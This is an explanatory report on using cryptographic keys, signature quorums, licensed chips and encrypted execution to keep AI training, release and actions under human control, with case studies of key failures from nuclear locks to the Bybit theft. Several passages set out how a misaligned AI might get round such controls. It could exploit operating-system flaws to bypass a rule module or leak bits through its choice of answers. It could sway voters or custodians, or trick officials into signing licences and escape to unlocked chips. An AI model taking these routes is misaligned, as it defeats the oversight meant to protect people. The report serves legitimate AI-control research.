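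Key holders with separate devices can still be misled by the same bad information. Nine officials may all rely on one technical committee to tell them whether a request is safe. If an attacker corrupts the committee's advice, the officials will use uncompromised devices to sign the wrong licence. The same can happen without a shared adviser if all nine read the same safety evaluation, or if the developer supplies the only description of the work. Nine approvals based on the same false document are no better evidence than one. Thieves have stolen cryptocurrency guarded by quorums by exploiting what the signers had in common.

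Holders may also share an employer. In *Part III* of a series on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) observe that a state could divide its votes among several representatives, but would have an incentive to make them all vote the same way. If three governments each control three of the nine shares, a 7-of-9 rule requires all three governments, and a 5-of-9 rule requires two. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the risk that a quorum is compromised is 0.1 per cent under the 7-of-9 rule and 2.8 per cent under the 5-of-9 rule. Both are far above the risks with nine independent holders.

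Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs that don't trust each other's hardware could each make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors produced different outputs, so a back door in one would not be enough to get round the rules. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trusted, perhaps nested enclosures made by different blocs. Using two processors could raise the overhead from, for example, 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent. It would not catch a mistake in the specification, because both processors would reproduce it.

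### Voting rules for FlexHEG

Aarne and Petrie describe how states could share control of FlexHEG's rules. In their basic version, the approvers are a few major states or groups of states, and the factory puts all their public keys into each guarantee processor. New rules take effect only if every approver signs them. The chips lock when their rules expire, so if the approvers can't agree on an update in time, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old rules.

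Requiring consensus protects each approver from rules aimed at it, such as a limit on a type of chip used mainly by its own companies. It also makes the rules hard to tighten, because the approver least worried about a danger can block action on it. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them will be unworried. Smaller states could have a say by acting together as a single approver.

A supermajority would let most states overrule a reluctant one. States could have different numbers of votes, and even some large companies might negotiate for a vote. A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change that requires k out of n, one more than Aarne and Petrie write. Under a 7-of-9 rule, a state with two votes could not block a change, because the other seven votes would be enough to pass it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, which would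 bring back the veto in practice.

If chips stop working when their rules expire, an approver can shut them down by refusing to sign an update. A state that had secretly found a way round the lock on its own chips could refuse every update and shut down everybody else's. Allowing approvers to extend the old rules reduces that danger but creates another. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then privately extend the old ones for some of its own data centres, whose chips couldn't detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but among three approvers, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign conflicting extensions, though they leave the details to further research.

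Operating licences could use the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough to run chips. No state could then disable another's chips unless all the others joined it.

| Arrangement | Whose signatures keep the chips running | Who can stop them by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All approvers must sign updates, with no extensions | Every approver | Any one approver |
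| All must sign updates, but a majority can extend old rules | A majority | Enough approvers to deny a majority, such as two of three |
| Updates need k of n votes, with no extensions | Any k votes | Any n − k + 1 votes |
| A licence from any one state is enough | One state | Only all the states together |

The last arrangement protects states the most from one another but protects people the least from a misaligned AI, which would need to win over or deceive only one government. The first does the reverse. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome a veto for every major power, since AI development would then need every power's consent. They think such a veto would be more practical if it applied only to chips used for AI research, so that a deadlock didn't shut down hospitals or other critical services.

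A chip whose rules have expired could also fall back on a baseline ruleset instead of locking completely. Small clusters could still run any computation, and certain work that the authorities had once approved, such as running a particular model, might remain permitted for ever. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. It would make an expired ruleset less disastrous, so states might more readily accept being outvoted. But if officials had approved a dangerous model by mistake, the baseline could allow it to keep running after they withdrew their consent. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult to build into early versions of FlexHEG.

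States might also want limits on what future rules can contain, but nobody knows how to turn a principle such as "do not disadvantage particular states" into a test that a processor can apply. A ratchet that only lets the rules become more permissive is easier to build, and the simplest way to do it is to let owners decline updates. This would protect owners from abusive new restrictions, but regulators could not tighten the rules if a new danger appeared.

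The approval rule may be open to change. Petrie and Aarne, in their companion report on the technical design, allow different kinds of update to need different approvers, and allow an update to change the conditions for accepting later ones. States could then replace a member government that had collapsed or add a new one. But an attacker who obtained a full set of approvals once could also install a rule requiring only his own signature from then on. Changes to the quorum should therefore need more signatures and a longer delay than ordinary updates.

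For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie think that verification without locked chips would probably be more stable, if it could deal with the dangers. If one state broke the agreement, the others could respond at once, whereas locked chips might hold them back while the cheating state pulled ahead. This reasoning assumes that the threat of retaliation deters cheating. It may deter a government, but there is less reason to expect it to deter a misaligned AI.

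### Missing signatories

No one has built a prototype in which several parties must sign before a training run can start. Ansari lists open questions about such a system, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the signatories, what to do when one doesn't respond, and how much delay signing would add. He finds that proposals to let several jurisdictions share the power to disable chips are also still concepts without detailed designs.

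The cryptography should add little delay, since FROST needs only two rounds of messages. Key holders will take much longer to read a request and decide. Threshold signatures also solve part of the problem of managing keys, though someone still has to run the first key generation, check that departing holders have erased their shares, and replace holders who die.

Unresponsive holders are harder to deal with, because a lock can't distinguish refusal from a lost connection. Under a 7-of-9 rule that treats silence as refusal, three missing people can stop the chips. If silence instead counts as consent after a deadline, an attacker can get approval by cutting honest holders off from the network. Lowering the quorum after a delay is a compromise with the same weakness. If 7-of-9 becomes 5-of-9 after two days, an attacker with five shares only needs to keep the other holders from responding until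 then. Appointing deputies would be safer, as long as each replaced a particular holder and the quorum stayed the same, but every deputy with a working share would give an attacker another person to target.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, the factory installs the approvers' public keys when it assembles the device, so states would need to agree on the first approvers before the chips were delivered.

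## How could keys govern a model's training, release and output?

A chip licence limits how much an operator can compute, whatever the computation is for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists several quantities a chip could measure, such as running time, energy use or multiplications. Patterns in this kind of data can show that a cluster is training an AI. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their work. But the data doesn't reveal what the finished AI will be able to do.

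To control a particular model, key holders have to approve something more specific than an amount of work. Researchers have proposed four ways of doing this:

| What the key controls | What people do with the key | What enforces their decision | What their approval leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sign a description of the planned run | The chips and the software that starts jobs on them | What the finished model will be like |
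| Release | Sign the finished model's weights | The servers that load the weights | How the model will behave in situations nobody tested |
| Actions | Sign rules for what the AI may do | A module between the AI and the equipment it controls | Whether the rules cover every danger |
| Output | Decrypt what the AI has produced | The encryption | Whether the output is safe to use |

### Approving a training run

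Sastry and colleagues would require every approver's signature for large training runs and for the riskiest jobs that use a finished model. They suggest that only extreme scenarios may justify such control, and they leave most of the engineering questions unanswered.

The approvers would probably sign a hash of the training program, its settings and its data. If the developer then changed a single file, the hash would no longer match and the run would not start.

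Requiring approvers to sign the exact files for a training run may be too strict in practice. Large runs take weeks or months, and engineers often adjust the settings or replace faulty data along the way, so the approvers would have to sign again after every change. If the signatures covered only a general description, such as a language model trained with at most 10²⁶ operations, the developer could make important changes that nobody had reviewed.

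The check also has to work across thousands of chips, each handling only a small part of the run. A computer would therefore have to check the approvers' signatures once and then authorise each chip's share of the work. Anyone who took over that computer could add unapproved work.

An inspector could check afterwards whether the developer had followed the approved training plan. Ansari describes a method in which the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data the model has just learned from. The inspector repeats a few stretches of the training and compares the results. Ansari thinks the method still needs research. Even if it worked perfectly, it would show only that the developer had followed the plan.

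The approvers of a training run have to sign before there is a model to test. They can judge the training recipe and the developer's precautions, and perhaps make predictions from smaller models. They would have more control if the chips required a new signature at intervals during the run, so that the approvers could test each saved version before training continued.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might let developers prove claims about a training run to approvers, such as how much computing it will use, without revealing commercially sensitive details. Ansari reports that such proofs are still too inefficient for verifying training on this scale.

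If the rule applied only above a certain amount of computing, developers could also avoid it by staying below that amount. Ansari lists several ways, including training a new model to imitate a larger one and enlarging a model after its initial training. A developer could instead use a smaller model and give it more computing time for each answer.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that an approver could use a veto to block useful research, perhaps including research that would make AI safer.

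### Signing the finished weights

Release approval comes after training, so the approvers can test the model first. If they are satisfied, they sign a hash of its weights. A model with 8 billion weights may fill 16 gigabytes, but its hash can be just 256 bits long. Before a server loads the model, it recomputes the hash, which changes if even one weight has changed, and checks the signature.

Computers already check ordinary software this way. In *Governable AI* (2025), Wang, Liang and colleagues turned on a standard Linux feature that requires valid signatures, then altered a signed program. Linux blocked it from running. The same kind of check could cover a file of weights, so release approval is probably the easiest of the four controls to build, at least where the server's owner cooperates. Ansari notes that cloud companies can already refuse to deploy unlicensed models. However, a customer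 could move to a company in another country or buy their own machines.

A chip licence could enforce the decision on owners who don't cooperate. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a licence that specifies a model, a computing budget, a start and end date, and a policy. Because the licence expires, the approvers keep some power over the model after its release. Petrie's security blocks could not enforce such a licence alone, because they only count operations. The chip would also need a protected area that could attest to which weights it was running. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that this technology did not yet work across several AI chips at once, which the largest models require, though Nvidia had said it would add support.

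Signed weights would protect against tampering. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. The altered model then answered most harmful requests. Its weights would have a different hash, so a locked server would reject them. The server would also have to check any add-on files, because developers often store such changes separately from the original weights. Harmless changes would fail the check too, so a developer who compressed a model to make it cheaper to run would need a new signature.

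The same weights can be much more dangerous in one setting than another. Approvers might test a model as a chat assistant, and its owner might later connect it to a bank account or laboratory equipment without changing the weights. The approvers could reduce this risk by also signing a list of the tools the model may use, perhaps as part of the policy in Chandra and colleagues' licence. They would still have tested only a sample of the situations the model will meet.

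### Signing rules for what an AI may do

Wang and colleagues would let an AI choose its own actions within rules that people have signed. Their main example is a self-driving car. The AI sends each command to a rule enforcement module, which runs on a separate computer connected to the steering, motor and brakes. The module checks the command against the rules and the state of the car, then passes it on, replaces it with a permitted one, or does nothing. One rule might cap the steering angle based on the car's speed.

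A person could not approve each command in time. Wang and colleagues point out that people need at least a tenth of a second to begin a physical action, while a processor core can execute billions of instructions in a second. People therefore sign the rules in advance:

1. An official plugs a USB key, which holds a private key on a protected chip, into an offline terminal.
2. The terminal computes a hash of the rules, and the USB key signs it.
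3. Someone copies the rules and the signature to the car.
4. The module checks the signature with its built-in public key and loads the rules only if it is valid.

The terminal can stay off the rest of the time. Officials use a second terminal and a different private key to sign the module's own software. Wang and colleagues also allow for a quorum, such as a parliamentary majority, to sign the rules.

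They claim to prove that this arrangement is safe even against an AI that wants to cause a catastrophe, has unlimited intelligence and knows every flaw in the system. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

- The computer's signature check ensures that the module is the one officials signed.
- The module's signature check ensures that the rules are the ones officials signed.
- There is a set of rules that turns every possible command into an acceptable one, whatever the situation.
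- Therefore, the car receives only acceptable commands.

The third step is an assumption, and it covers most of what a passenger would want proved. The proof uses the same symbol for the perfect rules and the signed ones, so it assumes they are identical. Even if perfect rules exist, officials may not have found them. (One of the proof's axioms also fits RSA but not the elliptic-curve signatures that the design allows, though this would be easy to fix.) Wang and colleagues say that the completeness of the rules is "beyond the scope of this paper". They aim to stop an AI from getting round whatever rules people choose, which is useful but much less than proving that the AI is safe.

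Perfect rules for screening a car's commands may not even exist. If the car is already skidding towards a wall, every available command may lead to a crash, and doing nothing can be as dangerous as a bad command. The rules would also have to catch commands that look harmless individually but cause harm in sequence.

The proof also depends on the AI being able to act only through the check, which security engineers call complete mediation. Wang and colleagues assume that the AI and the car's controls are on separate devices and that the AI can attack only through software or networks. The operating system lets only the module send commands to the controls, so the AI would have to compromise the operating system to bypass the module. Wang and colleagues rely on signature checks to prevent such a compromise.

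But a signature shows that the operating system is an unaltered copy, which can still have flaws. After the computer had started, an AI might exploit one of them by sending a specially constructed command, leaving the signed file untouched. The prototype runs on Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code, and Wang and colleagues assume an AI that knows every flaw in it. They argue convincingly that engineers could exhaustively test a small module but not Linux. A much smaller operating system would reduce the risk.

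The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to plan routes on square grids where some squares were blocked. The model was tested ten times on each of ten random maps per grid size. Without the module, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time on 3×3 grids, 70 per cent on 5×5 grids and 10 per cent on 7×7 grids. With the module rejecting illegal moves and prompting the model for new ones, it succeeded every time. This shows that the module can correct mistakes when the rules are complete, as they easily can be on a small grid. It is weak evidence about an AI that attacks the module, since GPT-4o-mini was only planning routes. In a separate test, the operating system blocked a program that tried to open the controls directly, but the program did not try to exploit a flaw.

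The design suits machines with a limited set of commands, such as cars or perhaps power stations. An AI that writes software or advises a government can do harm with ordinary sentences, and nobody knows how to write exact rules that allow only the safe ones.

### Keeping an AI encrypted

An AI could also run without anyone's approval, but in encrypted form, so that nobody could read what it produced without a key. This relies on a way of calculating with encrypted numbers. The earlier RSA example can show the idea, because RSA can encrypt as well as sign. To encrypt a number, cube it, divide by 55 and keep the remainder:

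- 2 becomes 8.
- 3 becomes 27.
- Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 27 = 216, which leaves 51.
- 51 is also the encrypted form of 6, because 6³ = 216.

A computer given only 8 and 27 can therefore multiply 2 by 3 without decrypting either number or the answer. Only someone with the private key, which is also 27 in this example, can turn 51 back into 6, although anyone could guess the answer with numbers this small. This simple form of RSA can only multiply. Fully homomorphic encryption can also add, and a computer can build any calculation out of additions and multiplications.

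Paul Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using it to contain a superintelligent AI that might be hostile. He worried that such an AI could influence the world even through the heat or radiation from its computer. His procedure has four steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's program and the information it needs, and keep the private key well away from the computer.
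2. They run the encrypted AI, which produces an encrypted answer.
3. They destroy the AI and run an automatic safety test on the answer while it is still encrypted.
4. They decrypt a single binary digit, which shows whether the answer passed. If it failed, they read nothing more.

If the encrypted AI could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, someone could break the encryption by using that effect to distinguish the AI from an encrypted harmless program. The AI is therefore contained as long as the encryption is secure and the private key does not leak. Christiano warned that the key might leak through radiation when the operators used it.

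The automatic test is a bigger problem. In Christiano's main example, the hostile AI must design a second AI that a computer can verify is friendly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied that people were very unlikely to be able to verify a friendly AI designed by a hostile one before they could build a friendly AI themselves. A defender of the scheme agreed that the test was its weak point.

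Christiano's more modest suggestion was to ask only questions with a single answer that a computer can check. If the operators ask for the two prime factors of a large number, they can check the answer by multiplying, and the AI can only give it or withhold it. If 1,024 answers would pass the check, the AI could send a ten-bit message by choosing among them. Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, compares the AI to a hostile genie in a bottle who can speak only through a filter.

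Encryption also makes an AI extremely slow. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small language model on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. One pass through the model took 366 seconds on an H100, down from 1,652 seconds with an earlier method. Without encryption, the same pass involves about 2 trillion operations, which an H100 can do in something like a hundredth of a second, so encryption slowed the model by a factor of tens of thousands.

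Fan and colleagues encrypted the input but not the weights, because they were protecting users' privacy. Christiano's scheme would need to encrypt both, which would be slower still. More chips may not help much. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system ran more slowly on eight graphics chips than on four, because the connections between them were too slow. *Cachemir* (2026) extends encrypted computing to text generation, but the largest model it tests also has only 8 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models.

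A later forum post, *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, proposes splitting the decryption key among secret custodians. A quorum of them would have to take part whenever anyone sent the AI a readable message or read its reply. If the custodians noticed dangerous behaviour, they would destroy enough shares of the key to make a quorum impossible. The AI could keep computing, but unless someone had kept copies of the shares, it could no longer understand messages from people or make itself understood.

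The proposal also calls for training the AI under encryption, so that its weights would be useless to a thief. At the speed Fan and colleagues achieved, one H100 would take about 90,000 years just to process a trillion tokens once, and training takes more computation per token. According to the post itself, such an AI could not compete economically with an ordinary one.

One reply objected that custodians are the most vulnerable part of the scheme, because they must see the decrypted output to notice that something is wrong. Reading everything slows the AI further and gives it a chance to influence them, while reading only a sample means they may miss the dangerous part. Another reply suggested that a physical switch for the server room, with keys for several people, would achieve nearly the same thing. The proposer answered that a thief could run weights stolen from an ordinary server room,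 but not encrypted ones. Encryption does help against theft, but it does not help custodians recognise a harmful answer.

### Who decides and who signs

When people sign a training plan, a set of weights or a list of rules, their signature proves that they approved it, but not that it is safe. Decrypting an answer doesn't make it safe either. Safety has to be judged separately, and Chandra and colleagues build this separation into their scheme for governing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

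The people affected by an agent would use a special currency to support or oppose running it for the next period. To limit the influence of wealth, the scheme takes the square root of each contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares the totals. If five supporters contribute 4 each, their roots add up to 10 and their score is 100. A single opponent who contributes 36 has a score of 36, so the supporters win even though they contributed only 20 in total. An agent needs a larger margin to start running than to continue.

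The chip checks only the licence, not the vote behind it, so whoever holds the private key could license an agent that lost the vote or refuse to license one that won. Chandra and colleagues therefore treat the key holder as the real governing authority. They suggest giving the key to a regulator or an independent custodian, or splitting it among representatives of the people affected.

Separate safety evaluators would decide how much computing power the agent could safely use, and even a unanimous vote could not raise that limit. Voters would decide whether to run the agent within it. Afterwards, the hardware could attest to which model had run and how much it had computed, but not to whether it had harmed anyone. An auditor or a court-like body would have to decide that, and people could challenge its findings.

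An agent might also influence its own voters, for example by behaving well until they trust it. Chandra and colleagues call this the central open problem. They limit their scheme to agents whose effects people can mostly reverse, such as one that allocates electricity in a city, and exclude weapons and general-purpose chatbots. Where the harm could be catastrophic, they would let the safety limits override the vote, so the people who set those limits and those who hold the key would decide.

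## How well have people kept keys outside AI?

Nobody has yet run a licensing scheme for AI chips, so evidence of how well people would keep the keys has to come from other fields. The United States has put coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and outside experts have helped guard the internet's most important signing key since 2010. There is no public record of anyone misusing either, though both have had embarrassing incidents. People have done much worse at keeping the keys for wiretapping, email and cryptocurrency.

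### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States kept nuclear weapons at bases across Europe and assigned some of the weapons to allied forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains President Kennedy's order to fit locks to all of these weapons, including those held by American forces. According to the National Security Archive, the locks were a response to fears that an ally might seize a weapon or that a deranged person might fire one.

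Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things a lock might do, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. Stop a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or country that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing precautions already achieved the first, at least in part. The available locks could not fully achieve the last, which would require a weapon to destroy itself if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

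Most of the weapons would not work without a preset number. Any level of command could hold the number, and in an emergency the government could release it to the American officer guarding the weapon. The weapon would then be just as ready to fire as it had been without a lock, as Wiesner pointed out, and just as easy to misuse.

Under the present system, described in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, missile crews can't launch without a code sent from outside. The two-person rule requires at least two screened people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The last requirement would also make sense for AI approvals, because a second official who can't tell a dangerous training run from a safe one adds little.

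The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) says measures such as locks "prevent or delay" unauthorised use, so the department does not treat its locks as unbreakable. "Sigma 14" access covers information on how someone might set off a weapon without authority. A later department directive bars people with this access from two-person teams that could get near a weapon. An AI licensing body could likewise separate the engineers who know a lock's weaknesses from the people who can touch the chips.

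### Were the launch codes all zeros?

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles, which were in silos in the United States. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that launch crews unlocked the missiles with the code 00000000 until 1977. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reported that the Air Force denied this to Congress.

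Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual, the code switches stay at 00000000 "under normal conditions". That proves little by itself, because a crew might have dialled in another code before a launch. But Blair says the launch checklist had no such step, and a crew member simply turned a switch. The 1978 checklist, by contrast, includes a step for inserting an unlock code.

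Blair's best evidence is a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to the history, the command had to remove the enabling code from the launch centres so that one crew member could sleep on duty without making an unauthorised launch possible. If Blair quotes it accurately, the crews had the code beside them until 1977, which matters more than whether it was eight zeros. A data centre that kept its licence-signing device on site for convenience would have the same weakness.

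According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the two-person rule. The command compensated by adding a lock that crews couldn't ignore.

Codes also need upkeep. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews change the Minuteman codes every year, which can take up to 20 hours at each site. Changing codes can limit the harm when crews are careless. The magazine's *ICBM Crew Punished* reports that a crew was disciplined after falling asleep while they had launch-code devices. The Air Force said that the codes had stayed in locked containers and that newer codes had already made them useless.

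A rarely used key can also go missing without anyone noticing. *Bill Clinton ‘Lost’ Nuke Launch Codes for Months* cites a memoir by General Hugh Shelton, who was told that the president's codes went missing for months around 2000. The story is second-hand, and another book dates the loss to 1998.

### The signing key for the internet's directory

Browsers look up web addresses in a worldwide directory called the domain name system. Signatures on the top level of that directory, the root zone, let other computers check that nobody has altered its entries.

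IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) describes how people guard the root zone's main signing key. IANA manages the root zone as part of ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names. It keeps the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two secure sites in California and Virginia. At least three of seven outside officers must be present to activate an HSM, and none of them may have ties to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that signs the root zone from day to day. If IANA lost its working equipment, five of the seven people who hold shares of the secret protecting the backups could restore that secret. Each of them must prove once a year that they still have their share, which should limit how long a loss goes unnoticed.

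All the officers' smart cards have the same PIN, 11223344, and IANA prints it in the policy. Publishing the PIN doesn't expose the key, because a thief would still need the cards, the HSM and a way into the building. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes inside the guarded sites, and the officers take home only the keys to the boxes. The Minuteman code of eight zeros was a more serious weakness because the crews already had everything else they needed to launch.

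The root key is a continue key and the closest working equivalent to a chip licence. Each signature lasts at most 21 days. About every three months, the officers attend a ceremony to sign the next quarter's batch. If the ceremonies stopped, computers that check the signatures would eventually reject the root zone.

That made it a serious matter when staff in California found, the day before a ceremony in 2020, that a safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault posed no threat to the material inside. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, told participants that the organisers also had a complete replica site in Virginia. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, then announced a new start time, about three days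 later than planned.

The delay did no harm because the ceremony was preparing signatures for the quarter that began in April. If officials had been meeting on a Thursday to renew a chip licence that expired on Friday, the same fault would have stopped every chip over the weekend.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the outside officers at home. Domain Incite (2020) warned that the signature checks would start to fail in July if no ceremony took place. Four officers sent their safe deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020). ICANN planned to generate nine months' worth of signatures instead of three. IANA had changed its policy to allow this only 16 days before the ceremony.

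The arrangement kept the internet's directory working, but it suspended the rule that insiders could not use the key alone. An attacker might try to cause an emergency to get the same kind of exception.

Signing far ahead has the same drawback as letting owners hoard chip licences, so IANA's policy requires the operator to hold back the extra signatures until closer to when they are needed. In the meantime, however, the operator's staff decide whether to release them, and the outside officers have no say.

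### Replacing the root key in 2026

On 11 October 2026, the root zone switched to a new signing key. The change was difficult because computers worldwide store the old public key, much as locked chips would. According to ICANN, a computer that updates itself accepts a new key only after detecting it for 30 days. ICANN published the new key in January 2025, and by July 2026 more than 95 per cent of the computers that reported their status had accepted it.

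JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN completed the switch to a new key-signing key as planned but was assessing reports that it had affected some systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027.

IANA's policy sets a key's expected life at about five years, but the old one had been in use for eight. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and a move to new HSMs. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* also lists a replacement generated in 2023, which IANA abandoned before using it.

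This was an orderly change of a key that nobody had stolen. After a theft, ICANN would have had to choose between cutting off computers that weren't ready and leaving the thief able to sign. A regulator who relied on Petrie's hardwired blocks would not have that choice.

### Clipper

In 1993, the US government proposed an encryption chip called Clipper, which would protect phone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The government would keep a copy of each chip's secret unit key, divided between two agencies. Many people objected to the government holding the keys at all, and the chip also had a technical flaw.

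Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes how the Clipper chip worked. Before two chips could communicate, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the temporary key for that conversation, encrypted with the sender's unit key. Police could ask the two escrow agencies for the unit key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip refused to work without a valid one, which made it a lock like those proposed for AI chips.

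Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and published the results in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994). The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the field contained the right temporary key. It relied instead on a checksum, a short number computed from the conversation's details. The field held 128 bits, of which the sending chip's identity took 32 and the encrypted key took 80, leaving 16 for the checksum.

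Sixteen binary digits allow 65,536 combinations, so one random fake in 65,536 would pass. A computer could keep generating fakes until one passed. The user could then have an encrypted conversation with an unmodified chip, while the police received a field with no useful information.

The user had made the agencies' keys useless, although neither agency had lost or misused one. NIST (1994) replied that the government had met its basic aim of providing secure communications that still allowed lawful wiretaps. That may have been true of people who used the chip as supplied, but serious criminals had the most reason to tamper with it.

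Petrie's blocks would check a full digital signature, which nobody could find in 65,536 guesses. But they must also fit into a small space, and Clipper was vulnerable because its designers saved space on the check. An outsider with a prototype found Clipper's flaw, which is a good argument for letting outsiders attack a chip lock before a factory builds it into millions of chips.

### Microsoft's signing key

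When someone logs in to a Microsoft email account, the company's servers issue a token, a signed message showing that the person has permission to enter. In May 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 began forging tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, cites assessments that the group has ties to China. The hackers got into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

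Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021, but staff replaced such keys by hand and stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. No automatic alert warned them of the key's age. Officials in charge of AI licences would face the same temptation to leave an old key in place, because a botched replacement could stop every chip.

The theft was much worse because Microsoft's servers also accepted the stolen key for government email. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but Microsoft had not properly updated the software that distinguished consumer keys from business keys. A chip lock could fail in a similar way if it accepted a key meant for testing or for a different group of chips.

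The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive subscription. After the department reported the problem, Microsoft took ten days to realise that someone was forging tokens. It then investigated 46 possible explanations, including a dishonest insider and a quantum computer. When the board finished its review, nine months after the discovery, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

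A licence forged with a stolen key looks valid because its signature is real. A licensing body could look for forgeries by comparing the licences it had issued with those that chips had used. But it would need reliable records from the chips, and the chips' owners might be the people who stole the key.

### Ronin and Bybit

One key was enough to sign in Microsoft's case, but Ronin, a blockchain network built for an online game, required signatures from five of nine validators to release funds. In March 2022, thieves obtained five of the nine keys and took cryptocurrency worth about $600 million. The FBI later blamed North Korean hackers.

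Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators. A separate organisation ran the fifth, but it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission. The thieves could therefore get the five signatures they needed by breaking into Sky Mavis alone. Nobody noticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw money and couldn't.

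Ronin had nine keys, but by the time of the theft its safety depended on one company. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into any one organisation, this dependence raises the risk of losing a quorum to 10 per cent, from the 0.09 per cent given earlier for nine independent holders.

In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal the signers' keys. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that supplied the wallet software, and altered the web page that the signers used. The page showed a routine transfer between the exchange's own wallets, which several authorised people approved, but the message they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet holding the money. The FBI blamed North Korea for this theft too.

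All the signers used their own keys, and every signature was valid. Extra signers would have helped only if at least one of them had checked the message in some other way. Officials who approve a hash of an AI model's weights would face a similar problem, since nobody can tell which model a hash represents by looking at it. At least one signer should compute the hash on separate equipment, with software from a different supplier.

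### What went wrong in each case

| Type of failure | Where it happened | How it came to light | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key copied | Microsoft, Ronin | A customer's alert at Microsoft, a failed withdrawal at Ronin | Retiring old keys and permissions, and spreading shares across separate organisations |
| Holders deceived | Bybit | The money disappeared | Checking the message on independent equipment |
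| Holders coerced | None of these cases | – | Holders in different places, who cannot sign alone |
| Key unavailable | Root zone, twice in 2020 | Routine maintenance, then the pandemic | More signatures in reserve and deputies from outside ICANN |
| Lock bypassed | Clipper | Blaze's tests on a prototype | A longer check and earlier testing by outsiders |
| Key left beside the lock | Minuteman before 1977, on Blair's account | A former officer's claims and declassified records | Sending the code from outside |

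The empty row does not show that coercion is rare. Criminals have kidnapped cryptocurrency owners to make them hand over their money, and someone who holds a key alone has little defence. Bellovin's (2004) talk on nuclear locks lists "rogue (or pressured)" American troops among the threats the locks address. Keeping the code elsewhere helps because attackers can't get it by threatening a crew who don't know it.

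In most of the failures, the cryptography worked as intended. Clipper was a partial exception because its checksum was too short, but Blaze did not have to break the cipher. The other attackers exploited an old key, a forgotten permission and a fake web page.

### How far these cases apply to AI

All the known attackers were human, and an AI might not share their limits. Microsoft believes, for example, that an earlier disruption of Storm-0558's network forced the group to use equipment that was easier to trace. An AI might also be better at deceiving people or finding flaws.

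The Bybit thieves needed to deceive the signers only once, because they could leave with the money. An AI that tricked officials into signing a one-week licence would have to trick them again the next week, unless it used the time to escape to unlocked chips. Stealing the key would be more useful, because it could be used repeatedly. Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

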